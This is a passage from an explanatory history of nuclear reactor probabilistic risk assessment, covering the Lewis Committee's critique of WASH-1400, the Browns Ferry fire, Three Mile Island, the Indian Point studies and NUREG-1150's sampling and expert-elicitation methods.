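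The more confident members were relying on early warnings, whose value depends on how many come before each accident. Suppose the missing sequences add 10⁻⁴ melts per reactor-year and the last safeguard in each fails one time in 100. Plants would come within one failure of a melt about three times in 300 reactor-years, so a record with no such events would be fairly reassuring. If the last safeguard fails one time in ten, the expected number drops to 0.3, and the same record would be only weak evidence that the missing sequences are rarer than supposed.

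The committee seems to have overrated such warnings elsewhere in its report. It imagined an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100, and wrote that the first two would occur some 10,000 times before the accident had even a 1 per cent probability. But the first two would occur together about once in 10,000 trials, and the third would then have a 1 per cent chance of occurring too.

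### How a common cause slips through

The study team argued that common causes did not need to be listed separately because they already account for part of each component's failure rate. Defenders of the study added that a fire or an earthquake can melt a core only through some event tree (a diagram that follows one mishap forward through each way it can develop) that ends in a melt. The committee agreed, but pointed out that the team had analysed only the trees that initially looked reasonably probable. An analyst may drop an accident that requires three separate failures as too improbable, even though a single fire could cause all three.

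The committee thought the best protection was to deal with the initiating causes, and it named eight: fire, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and missiles, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and tsunamis, and tornadoes and hurricanes. If plants had adequate defences against each cause and analysts could bound its contribution, much of the philosophical argument about common causes would no longer matter. This is more practical than listing billions of sequences, although a cause as broad as "human error" is hard to bound.

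Design defects are also hard to include in such a list. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a fairly low wind, while many other suspension bridges would fail that way only in a much stronger one. On the DC-10 airliner, a failed baggage door buckled the structure between the cabin and the baggage compartment, which the hydraulic lines ran along. Such defects do not show up in records of component failures until they have caused a failure.

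The committee also had examples from reactors. At Surry, the pressurised-water plant that the WASH-1400 team had studied in detail, some emergency pumps turned out to have less pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer specified. Steam generator tubes were cracking at Surry's second reactor and elsewhere, and if several broke during a loss-of-coolant accident, the emergency cooling might not work.

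### The Browns Ferry fire

The fire at Browns Ferry, a boiling-water plant near Decatur, Alabama, started at 12.20 pm on 22 March 1975. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam sealing the gap. According to an account published by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, the draught pulled the contents of fire extinguishers through the hole, so the flames went out and then came back. About 15 minutes passed before anyone raised the alarm. The plant's emergency procedure gave two different telephone numbers for reporting a fire, which caused further delay.

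In UCS's *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, Gary McChristian, a control room operator during the fire, recalls that the workers fighting it phoned to tell him the roof of the cable spreading room was collapsing. After hanging up, he realised that this roof was the control room floor.

The fire did more damage to a reactor's safety systems than any earlier event. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, which boils away its cooling water. To replace the water, the operators had to keep the pressure low using eleven relief valves. Seven failed early in the fire. The other four failed after five and a half hours, and the operators lost the ability to keep the pressure low. The only remaining source of water was a pump designed to drive the control rods, and it was too small to keep the core covered in the long term. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

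The committee credited the staff with saving the reactor, although the staff made mistakes, such as not using water on the fire early on. It also found serious failures of quality assurance. A rule required cables for duplicate safety systems to run far enough apart that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both, but the plant's cables were too close together. An analyst who assumed that the builders had followed the rule would have treated the systems as independent.

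This is one reason why fire did not appear in WASH-1400 as an important cause of accidents. Another is that event trees branch on yes-or-no questions, whereas fires differ in size, place and how soon someone puts them out. The committee wrote that fires do not easily fit the "straitjacket" of the method. Regulators had no fire calculations of their own because, according to the NRC, the fire rules of the time drew heavily on those for large non-nuclear industrial plants. However, the AEC's staff had already raised the issue of fire in its review of the draft.

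The committee was reluctant to treat the fire as proof that the list was poor, because when many rare events are possible, at least one is quite likely to happen. A bridge player dealt thirteen spades may get into the newspaper, although that hand is no less likely than any of the other 635 billion. The committee did not know whether this applied to Browns Ferry. The comparison seems weak, because people notice a remarkable hand only after the deal, while the AEC's staff had asked about this kind of fire in advance.

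### A 63 per cent chance from one observation

In the appendix that answered its critics, the study team estimated that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry had a one in 300 chance of ending in a core melt. Part of the calculation concerned the last four valves. If they had failed earlier, when the reactor was boiling off water faster, the danger would have been greater. The team assumed that the time to failure followed an exponential law, under which the probability of failure before time t is

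1 − e^(−t/t₀)

where t₀ is the average time to failure. It had one observation, five and a half hours, and used this as the average. The probability that the valves would fail before five and a half hours is then 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent.

This figure contains no information about the valves. If they had lasted ten minutes or ten days, the same procedure would have given a 63 per cent chance of an earlier failure. An exponential law suits parts that fail at random, at a rate that stays constant over time. These valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped because frequent use had emptied it. The committee compared the calculation to observing that a car has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and concluding that it has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next. (The exact figure is e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.)

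The exponential law probably exaggerated the danger when applied to the valves, but it could understate the danger when applied to repairs. If a repair takes an hour on average, the law gives a 15 per cent chance of finishing within ten minutes, even if just reaching the valve takes longer than that.

The committee declined to say whether one in 300 was more or less correct than other estimates. It also declined to call the fire a near miss, because that depends on how much of what happened was random. A meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of someone is a near miss because it could as easily have landed elsewhere, but the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet on a two-way street are not, because their drivers are steering them. The committee found few random elements in the fire, and none that dominated.

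The disputed figure matters for the committee's own test of significance. One such fire in about 300 reactor-years, with a one in 300 chance of a melt, gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, about a fifth of the study's total. A chance of one in 67 would be enough to double the total. The team's judgement that fires were insignificant therefore had a margin of less than a factor of five, and it relied on a calculation whose method the committee considered wrong. The frequency of such fires is also uncertain because it is estimated from a single fire.

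Four days after the Browns Ferry fire, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a special group to review it. Hanauer chaired the group and Levine was a member. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) reported on the lessons for the NRC. Two years later the Lewis Committee still thought people had spent too much time on blame and on whether the fire was a near miss, and too little on using it to quantify human behaviour, quality assurance and common-cause failure. It wanted "some impartial body" to do that analysis.

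### Earthquakes

The study team concluded that earthquakes add little to the risk, because severe ones rarely strike a given site and a plant would probably survive one. In its analysis, a core melt required at least two safety systems to fail. The committee found that the team had forgotten to account for the number of possible pairs of systems. The team also used the square-root model to estimate the chance of a joint failure, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once.

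These errors can combine, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant has ten safety systems, an earthquake has a 1 per cent chance of disabling each one, and the loss of any two melts the core. The chance of losing a particular pair is 0.01 per cent if the systems fail independently and 1 per cent if they always fail together, and the square-root model gives 0.1 per cent. But ten systems make 45 pairs, and the chance that at least two systems fail is about 0.4 per cent if they fail independently and 1 per cent if they all fail together. The square-root answer for one pair is therefore below the whole range of plausible answers for the plant.

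The committee also objected to how the team described earthquakes. A large earthquake releases energy along a long section of a fault, so treating it as a single point on the nearest fault is wrong. A building's response depends on the whole pattern of shaking, not peak acceleration alone. Moderate earthquakes can also shake the ground violently near the epicentre. A magnitude 5.1 earthquake had shaken Lewis's house, about 10 kilometres from the epicentre, with more than a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, but people 20 kilometres further away hardly felt it.

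Hsieh and Okrent had already made a rival calculation in *Some Probabilistic Aspects of the Seismic Risk of Nuclear Reactors* (1976). They considered how a plant would respond to different levels of acceleration and allowed for errors in its design and construction, which can greatly reduce the safety margins that engineers believe they have. They concluded that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The committee called their study the most detailed on some of these questions but did not adopt its result, because nobody had yet investigated the matter thoroughly enough to settle it. Still, the disagreement showed that the team's conclusion depended on its assumptions. Smith later noted, in *Observations on Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments (PRAs)*, that some studies suggested earthquakes dominate the risk to the public.

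### Human error in both directions

Workers at the Browns Ferry plant started the fire there and then saved the reactor. The committee suspected that WASH-1400 had missed some of the ways people affect accidents, both harmful and helpful. Workers can start an accident, make one worse while trying to follow procedures, or leave safety equipment disabled after maintenance. They can also stop an accident by operating equipment in ways nobody had planned.

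The study team had little data on any of this. It borrowed error rates from other industries, which the committee defended on the grounds that experience with well-trained people running other complex systems is relevant. Some operator actions work only if taken quickly, and this time limit was hard to build into the trees. Where the data were too weak or the trees too hard to draw, the team seems to have relied on expert opinion.

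The committee thought it quite likely that the team had significantly underrated the operators' ability to control accidents. It also thought the team might have overlooked some sequences in which human error has serious consequences, and it saw no easy way to balance the two. As with the error bands, the committee was not equally confident throughout its report. In the chapter on human factors, it admitted that it had "no quantitative basis" for its view of the operators, but in its list of findings it called the failure to give them credit "a major source of conservatism", meaning that it made the estimate too high.

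None of the Lewis Committee's seven members had professional expertise in human factors. They consulted several specialists, who seemed to agree that the study team had done well with poor data, but the committee noted that nobody had substantively reviewed the team's work on human factors. It was surprised that, after four years of review, so few outside reviewers had commented on a subject so central to the result.

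### The industry's reply

The committee had refused to say whether the core melt probability was too high or too low. In June 1979, EPRI concluded that the study was at most a factor of 4 too optimistic and most likely a factor of 12 too pessimistic. It also found the error range too small by a factor of 13. On *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought that even Rasmussen agreed the study had understated its uncertainty, which left the direction of the error in dispute.

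Science Applications, a contractor, had done the analysis for EPRI. According to Erdmann and Kelly's *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (1979), most of the original project staff had worked on WASH-1400. They knew the calculation well but were also judging their own work.

The factor of 12 came from a list of 27 items that EPRI thought the draft had treated inadequately. The analysts used their judgement to estimate the effect of each item that still applied to the final version. They divided the median core melt probability by 2 because plants improve with experience, by 3 for operator behaviour, and by another 2 for the location of pipe breaks and steam explosions together. They also added two uncertainties, a factor of 3 that came mainly from extending the results to 100 plants and a factor of 10 for inconsistencies in the analysis. These give a factor of 13 when combined as independent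 log-normal errors, or 20 when the study's original factor of 5 is included.

EPRI's summary of its comparison, however, describes the error bars as "too small by a factor of 13", which would normally mean 5 × 13 = 65. It also applies the factor of 12 to the mean, while Erdmann and Kelly apply it to the median. The table uses the same log-normal formulas as before to show how much these differences matter.

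| | WASH-1400 | EPRI, error factor 20 | EPRI, error factor 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, per reactor-year | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 95th percentile | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With an error factor of 20, the mean falls by a factor of 3.7, not 12. With an error factor of 65, it rises by almost a third. So EPRI's claim that the study was pessimistic holds for the median, but is much weaker for the expected number of accidents across many reactors.

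EPRI's reply was weakest on completeness. The analysts rated the effect of overlooked sequences as insignificant and left sabotage unquantified. They also excluded the Browns Ferry fire from the comparison because, they said, EPRI had completed its reviews before it happened, although the reviews came out in April and June 1975, after the fire. For their largest single correction, the factor of 3 for operators, they assumed that knowledgeable staff would often have hours to bring an accident under control. The committee expected the same but had no data to derive a number from. EPRI had firmer evidence on the shutdown system of pressurised-water reactors, where updated component data cut the calculated failure probability about tenfold. But WASH-1400 had already found that accidents involving failure of this system were not a leading risk for those reactors.

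The limit of 4 came from a separate argument that inferred the core melt probability for the rest of the century from the dates when reactors were expected to start operating. Four times the study's figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Ruling out anything higher with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a melt, fifty times as many as the committee had counted. Even 100 reactors running until 2000 would add only about 2,000. The limit therefore had to depend on further assumptions about how safe the reactors were. Erdmann and Kelly called it "a tentative conclusion", but EPRI's summary says the comparison "demonstrates" that the results "cannot be significantly optimistic".

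Three months before EPRI published the comparison, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania severely damaged a reactor core. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years is about 10 per cent. The accident was evidence against the limit, though a single accident could not prove it wrong.

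## What did the regulator do with the review?

The NRC replied to the Lewis Committee four months after it reported. On 18 January 1979 the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent a policy statement and a set of staff instructions to Udall and two other committee chairmen in Congress. In 1975 the NRC had announced WASH-1400 with a press release that called it "a soundly based and impressive work" and described fatal accidents at nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely than those from other human activities. The commissioners now accepted the committee's findings and took these positions:

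- They withdrew any past endorsement, explicit or implicit, of the executive summary.
- They agreed that the peer review of the study had been inadequate.
- They no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.
- They supported wider regulatory use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the general method of WASH-1400, which combines the probabilities of individual failures to estimate how often accidents happen and how much harm they do. They also expected the staff to use parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough.

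The NRC withdrew its support for the study's best-known number but endorsed the use of PRA, the study's method. A common account is that it rejected the whole study. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", and Bartel, who quotes it, writes that the commissioners had discredited the use of PRA. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report a few days later, Kendall spoke of "the repudiation of the central findings", which was accurate for the best-known number. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor maker, said the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement at all, but this was true only of the method.

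The decision's effect inside the agency was harsher than its wording. The NRC's blog history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes PRA as dead for two months. It quotes Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation, recalling that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### The instructions to the staff

The commissioners set different rules for different uses of the study and its method.

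| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ranking accident sequences by importance | Allowed where the cases were similar enough that poor data would not spoil the comparison |
| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Allowed if the staff explicitly considered the committee's criticisms |
| Estimating how often a particular subsystem fails | Allowed only with adequate data, and with either a stated uncertainty or a deliberately cautious analysis |
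| Comparing nuclear power with other risks | Allowed only with a statement of the wide uncertainty |
| Using the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Barred |
| Using the study's model of harm to license a particular site | Barred until the staff had refined and tested it |

Staff who compared nuclear power with other risks also had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below the limit set by operating experience. Von Hippel had raised this doubt in a footnote to the committee's report.

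The NRC also told its staff to send the committee's report and the new statement to every known recipient of WASH-1400, in the United States and abroad. From then on, copies of the study or its summary could go out only with both documents attached. The staff also had to search past and pending licensing decisions for any that had relied on the study.

The NRC told its staff to examine the committee's technical objections, from statistical methods to fires and earthquakes, and write detailed procedures for using PRA by 30 June. It did not tell anyone to recalculate the core melt probability or its range. The NRC had restricted the use of the existing estimate, which it considered unreliable, but it had no better one until NUREG-1150.

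### Three Mile Island

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, a pump failed in the system that carries heat away from the second reactor at Three Mile Island. According to Bartel, the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted.

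The accident combined three things that WASH-1400 had ranked as important: a transient (a disturbance in normal operation), a small leak and human error. Before the study, safety work had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. When a large pipe ruptures, the pressure drops at once, and automatic systems can flood the core with large, low-pressure pumps. In a small leak the pressure stays high, so the core depends on smaller, high-pressure pumps and on operators who understand what is happening. The Lewis Committee had already warned the NRC that its regulation and research did not adequately reflect WASH-1400's findings about transients, small leaks and human error.

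The Three Mile Island accident restored the study's reputation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits WASH-1400 with "prophetically identifying key safety weaknesses" that led to the accident. That credit is fair for the type of accident, but the team had not identified the actual sequence. Its analysis of the Surry plant included no case in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. The sequences are not directly comparable, because Surry was a Westinghouse plant and Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with different steam generators. In January, Lewis had proposed on television that an outside body investigate minor reactor incidents, as one does for aircraft accidents in the United States, to catch problems that theory alone would miss.

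The accident is weaker evidence about the study's probabilities. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos paper, found the study's probability for such a release of radioactivity consistent with an accident after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation. However, the release was small, so this does not test the figure for core melt. At the study's median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years is 2 per cent, and at the top of the study's stated range it is about 10 per cent. With the study's error factor of 5, the expected number of melts is 0.03, while with an error factor of 30 it is 0.17. The accident therefore fits a wider range better, although it is only one event, and the fuel only partly melted and stayed inside the reactor vessel.

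Several of the groups that investigated the Three Mile Island accident recommended more use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), according to *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office. These groups included a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny and the NRC's own special inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin. Their support for the method did not make WASH-1400's overall risk estimate any more reliable.

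Later research addressed several of the gaps the committee had found. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory developed a method for assessing earthquake risk, and Sandia National Laboratories studied human error and fire. Bartel writes that most of the new studies began after Three Mile Island. New rules came more slowly. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

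### The Zion and Indian Point studies

In late 1979 the NRC's staff began to suspect that a few plants near large cities, including Zion, near Chicago, accounted for an undue share of the total risk. In December the NRC gave Zion's owner, Commonwealth Edison, 60 days to evaluate new equipment, including "core ladles" to catch molten fuel and filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment building. According to an article by George Klopp of Commonwealth Edison, filed with the NRC's *Daily Highlight* (1982), the company produced a limited risk assessment within the deadline, which put the risk far below what the NRC had supposed, and then commissioned a full study. Plant owners now had a reason to pay for a PRA, because the result could affect what equipment the NRC required.

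The Zion analysts started with nearly 60 events that could set off an accident and grouped them into 13 categories. They traced these to nearly 10,000 possible core melt sequences. WASH-1400 had drawn a single curve showing how often accidents would cause at least a given number of deaths. Partly because of the Lewis Committee's criticism, the Zion analysts drew a family of curves, each with its own level of confidence, so a reader could see the uncertainty along with the estimate.

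Only three accident sequences dominated the risk at Zion. Earthquakes ranked first, although the WASH-1400 team had concluded that they hardly mattered. The failure of two closed valves between the reactor and a low-pressure cooling system ranked second. The AEC's staff had thought that the draft of WASH-1400 overestimated the probability of a very similar valve accident.

The owners of Indian Point, a site about as controversial because it is close to New York City, began a similar study in January 1980. More than 50 experts worked on it for about two years, and it filled some 6,000 pages. The firm of Pickard, Lowe and Garrick worked on both studies. GAO reported that the Indian Point analysts covered earthquakes, fires, floods, high winds and aircraft crashes. The analysts also added an "other" category to their accident frequencies for events nobody had thought of, although they could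 only judge how large it should be.

For the plant's second reactor, the mean core melt frequency was one in 2,100 per reactor-year, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. That is about six times the mean of 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ implied by WASH-1400's median and range. Fire made up 43 per cent of the second reactor's figure, earthquakes 30 per cent and wind 9 per cent. Without those three causes, it falls to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the WASH-1400 mean. So almost the whole difference came from kinds of causes that the earlier study had treated as minor or left out. This does not prove that WASH-1400 was wrong about Surry, since plants differ. Even the third reactor, on the same site, had a mean of only one in 5,300. This was partly because the second reactor's containment building had soil piled against one side, which made it more vulnerable to earthquakes, and the third reactor's did not.

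Both studies still relied on WASH-1400's model of harm. The analysts had modified it, for example to let the wind change direction during a release and to allow for local evacuation routes. In January 1979, the NRC had asked that the model be refined in this way before anyone used it to license a particular site.

### Checking the Indian Point study

Unlike the AEC staff in 1974, the NRC's reviewers calculated their own estimates. Sandia spent six months reviewing the accident sequences and revised their frequencies. After Sandia published its draft review in August 1982, the study team reworked some of its analysis, and Sandia included the changes in its final version that December. The NRC's staff, with help from the Brookhaven laboratory, then estimated the risk using Sandia's frequencies and separate models of the containment and the harm. Sandia also reviewed the Zion study, and *Review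 and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study* (Berry, 1984) covers the plant analysis.

| Core melt frequency, per reactor-year | Indian Point 2 | Indian Point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Study's median | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Study's mean | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Study's 90 per cent upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| NRC staff's estimate, before any fixes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

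The NRC's estimates for two reactors were about 2 and 3.5 times the study's means, and its estimate for the third was above the study's upper limit. But the NRC considered the differences insignificant. It thought the study's ranges were too narrow and that proper ones would have included its estimates. That may be true, but the NRC had not calculated a range, because it saw no mathematical way to account for problems such as missing accident sequences. If reviewers can widen a range until it includes their own estimate, any estimate will be consistent with the study.

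The check was also only partly independent, because Sandia and the NRC's staff assumed that the study accurately described the plants as designed and built. The Browns Ferry fire had shown that builders do not always follow the rules.

The size of the study was a problem again. Consultants who reviewed the fire analysis said they could not check every detail without redoing it. A Sandia analyst found some of the human-error estimates "difficult to impossible" to evaluate because their documentation was so poor. The groups opposing the plants at the NRC's hearings could not afford a PRA of their own, so they looked for particular flaws instead. According to an NRC transcript, the agency's staff offered to go through the study with the commissioners to help them understand its techniques and uncertainty.

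GAO relied on the study's reviewers and other experts rather than checking the study itself. In May 1983 it concluded that the study might represent the state of the art but shared two basic problems with every other PRA. Its results were uncertain, and they were hard to compare with those for other plants. Analysts had no standard method, and some studies left out earthquakes and fires. The NRC's staff had published a table in which two plants had the same core melt frequency, 4 × 10⁻⁴, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, so one plant's frequency could be a hundred times the other's. GAO also warned that without a standard method, analysts could choose methods that would give the answer they wanted. This matters more when a plant's owner pays for the study.

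GAO accepted that the Indian Point analysts had identified the main contributors to the risk, even if they could not establish its exact level. The NRC had drawn much the same distinction in 1979, when it allowed its staff to rank accident sequences. But the ranking depends on the same uncertain numbers as the level of risk. Sandia thought hurricanes would melt the core of the second reactor 20 times as often as the study estimated, a difference that other NRC reviewers called "modest in an absolute sense". If hurricanes made up half of the study's 9 per cent for wind, this correction would nearly double the total and move hurricanes from a minor cause to the largest, ahead of fire.

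## How did NUREG-1150 redo the analysis?

The NRC disowned WASH-1400's overall risk estimate in 1979 but took more than a decade to replace it. The replacement grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. Within a year of the accident, several people had pointed out to the NRC that the damaged reactor released far less radioactive material than WASH-1400 implied. While reassessing how much escapes in a severe accident, the agency decided to recalculate the whole risk at several plants. This history comes from a review committee's report, which Taylor (1990) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

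The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued drafts of NUREG-1150 in February 1987 and June 1989, and the final version in December 1990. According to the first volume, *Severe Accident Risks*, the agency wanted to update the 1975 estimates, find each plant's weak points and quantify the uncertainty. It described quantifying the uncertainty as a response to a principal criticism of WASH-1400. The results apply to five plants as they stood in about March 1988.

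| Plant | Location | Reactor and containment building | Causes of accidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry 1 | Near Williamsburg, Virginia | Pressurised-water; building kept below atmospheric pressure | Internal and external |
| Peach Bottom 2 | Near Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Boiling-water; early "Mark I" design | Internal and external |
| Sequoyah 1 | Near Chattanooga, Tennessee | Pressurised-water; beds of ice to condense steam | Internal only |
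| Grand Gulf 1 | Near Vicksburg, Mississippi | Boiling-water; later "Mark III" design | Internal only |
| Zion 1 | Near Chicago, Illinois | Pressurised-water; large, dry building | Internal only |

Surry and Peach Bottom were the two plants that WASH-1400 had studied. Sandia analysed every plant except Zion, which the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory and Brookhaven shared. The Battelle institute and Los Alamos also contributed. To estimate the accident frequencies at Zion, the analysts updated the owner's 1981 study, including the changes the NRC's reviewers had made to it by 1985.

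### From the first fault to the harm outside

The analysts began by visiting each plant and studying its drawings, procedures and maintenance records. They listed the events that could start an accident, followed each one forward with event trees, and used fault trees to calculate how often the safety systems would fail. This gave the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core. Core damage includes accidents in which nothing has melted yet. In a pressurised-water reactor, the analysts assumed that damage begins when the water falls below the top of the fuel and is not about to be restored.

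Most failure rates came from the operating record of commercial nuclear plants, so the analysts depended much less on refineries and chemical works than the WASH-1400 team had. They also had a better way to handle common-cause failures. Instead of the square-root bounding model, they used a beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its backups:

probability that all fail together = probability that one fails × beta

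The same calculation had given the WASH-1400 team its upper bound for the three control rods. Most of the beta factors came from EPRI, but EPRI had none for batteries, so the analysts took that one from other studies. Reviewers later asked for better evidence because the results depended heavily on the chance of losing all of a plant's batteries.

At Surry and Peach Bottom, the analysts also covered external events. For fires, they walked through each plant to see where the cables ran, identified the areas where a fire could do the most damage, and calculated whether it would disable equipment before anyone put it out. For earthquakes, they had two sets of estimates of how often the ground shakes at each strength, one from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and one from EPRI. The NRC considered both sound, so the analysts ran the calculation with each. The summary report leaves out the harm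 to the public from reactor accidents caused by earthquakes. The NRC reasoned that such an earthquake would itself kill people and wreck buildings over a wide region, and that there was no agreed method for estimating those losses to compare with the losses from the reactor accident.

The analysts then sorted the accident sequences into about 20 "plant damage states" per plant. Each state groups sequences that leave the plant in a similar condition, for example with high pressure in the reactor and no power for the sprays that cool the containment building. A second, much larger event tree traced what the molten core could do from each state. Its branches covered whether the reactor pressure drops before the core breaks through the vessel, whether hydrogen burns, and how much pressure the containment building must withstand. The building was assumed to fail if that pressure exceeded its strength.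 Early failures matter most, because people have had little time to leave and radioactive particles have had little time to settle inside the building.

To estimate the release, the analysts sorted 60 radioactive substances into nine chemical groups and followed each group from the fuel to the open air. Detailed computer models were too slow and costly to run for the hundreds or thousands of outcomes at each plant, so they wrote simple programs, called XSOR, that multiply the fractions escaping at each stage. If half of the iodine leaves the fuel, 40 per cent of that leaves the reactor and 10 per cent of that leaves the building, the release is 2 per cent. The American Nuclear Society's reviewers warned that only a few of the thousands of releases came from detailed models. The NRC answered that it had tuned XSOR to a detailed calculation for one accident and then predicted a similar accident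 quite well. That is a fairly easy test, because the two accidents were similar.

The last step was to estimate the harm to people. A computer program called MACCS simulated how each release would spread downwind under about 160 representative weather conditions, and estimated doses, early deaths and later cancers. In the main case, the analysts assumed that 99.5 per cent of the people within 10 miles would evacuate after an initial delay, which was much more optimistic than the assumption in WASH-1400. They also tested other assumptions, including one with no evacuation, in which people moved away only 12 to 24 hours after the radioactive cloud had passed.

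The second volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* gives the formula that joins these parts:

R = Σ f(h) × P(h→i) × P(i→j) × P(j→k) × C(k)

Here f(h) is the yearly frequency of initiating event h, P(h→i) is the probability that it leads to plant damage state i, P(i→j) is the probability that this state leads to outcome j for the core and the building, and P(j→k) is the probability that this outcome produces a release in group k. C(k) is the average harm from such a release, and the sum runs over every combination. Suppose an event happens once in 100 years, leads to core damage one time in 1,000, and breaks the building in a tenth of those cases. If half of those breaks cause a release that kills 200 people, this path adds 10⁻⁴ deaths a year to the risk.

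### Hundreds of risk calculations for each plant

NUREG-1150 used probability distributions for the inputs that seemed both very uncertain and important to the risk. It used single values for many others, partly because the analysts' computers could not have handled a distribution for every input. Some distributions came from statistics on plant equipment. Panels of experts supplied the distributions for the hardest questions, and the project's own analysts and specialists at the national laboratories supplied many of the rest.

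NUREG-1150 used Latin hypercube sampling to carry these distributions through the calculation. The method divides the range of each uncertain input into bands of equal probability, draws one value from each band, and pairs the values at random across inputs. This invented example has two inputs and five samples, so each input is divided into five bands of 20 per cent probability.

| Sample | Core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Probability that the building fails early | Frequency of early failure, per reactor-year |
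|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (band 1) | 0.6 (band 4) | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (band 2) | 0.02 (band 1) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (band 3) | 0.9 (band 5) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (band 4) | 0.1 (band 2) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ (band 5) | 0.3 (band 3) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Every band of both inputs appears exactly once. Five ordinary random draws would have a 33 per cent chance of missing the top band of an input. The five results in the last column are equally likely, so they form a rough distribution with a median of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a mean of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

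A single sample accounts for two-thirds of that mean. If the random pairing had put the highest frequency with the highest failure probability, the mean would have been at least 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about twice as high. The real calculation had the same weakness, although it used many more samples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that an estimated mean could vary by about a factor of two because of sampling alone.

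NUREG-1150 used 150 samples for Zion, 250 for Grand Gulf and 200 for each of the other three plants. Each sample set a value for every uncertain input, and the analysts then ran the formula from the initiating events to the harm. For Surry, this produced 200 complete risk estimates, which they sorted to find the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. They could also trace an unusually high result back to the inputs that caused it.

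NUREG-1150 linked some inputs instead of pairing them all at random. When a sample had a high probability for one human error, it also had high probabilities for similar errors, since an analyst who underestimates one kind of mistake probably underestimates others. Random pairing would have let errors in the estimates cancel out and made the final range too narrow.

The analysts used the same values of C(k) in every sample because the schedule left no time to study the uncertainty in the harm that a given release causes. They averaged over the weather, but the final ranges do not reflect uncertainty about the effects of radiation or how well an evacuation would go. The range in WASH-1400 also left out uncertainty about the biological effects of radiation.

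The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged that the missing uncertainty could be at least as large as the uncertainty in how the molten core and the containment building would behave. If the calculated risk had an error factor of 10 and the missing uncertainty was independent and equally large, the full error factor would be about 26. The NRC planned to start work on the missing uncertainty in 1991.

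The finished distributions depend on opinion as well as data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described a distribution that comes from experts as one "of belief rather than of knowledge", and cautioned that the true value might lie outside the experts' range.

### How the experts gave their opinions

WASH-1400 had also relied on expert opinion, but readers often could not tell where. For NUREG-1150, the analysts recorded the questions they asked the experts, the experts' answers and their reasons. They chose questions where the uncertainty was large, the effect on risk was probably large, and no widely accepted data existed. Panel members could add or drop questions, and the seven panels ended up considering 28, such as how often the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps fail and how much radioactive iodine escapes late in an accident.

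Each panel had between three and ten members from the nuclear industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis Committee, was among the experts on accident frequency. The organisers looked for people with different points of view.

Specialists in decision analysis first taught the experts to express their judgements as probabilities. The specialists warned that people tend to be too sure of their estimates, and had the experts practise on almanac questions with known answers, because feedback can reduce this overconfidence. Researchers, plant staff and other interested parties then presented evidence to the panels, often for several days. The experts also received written descriptions that suggested how to break each question into smaller ones.

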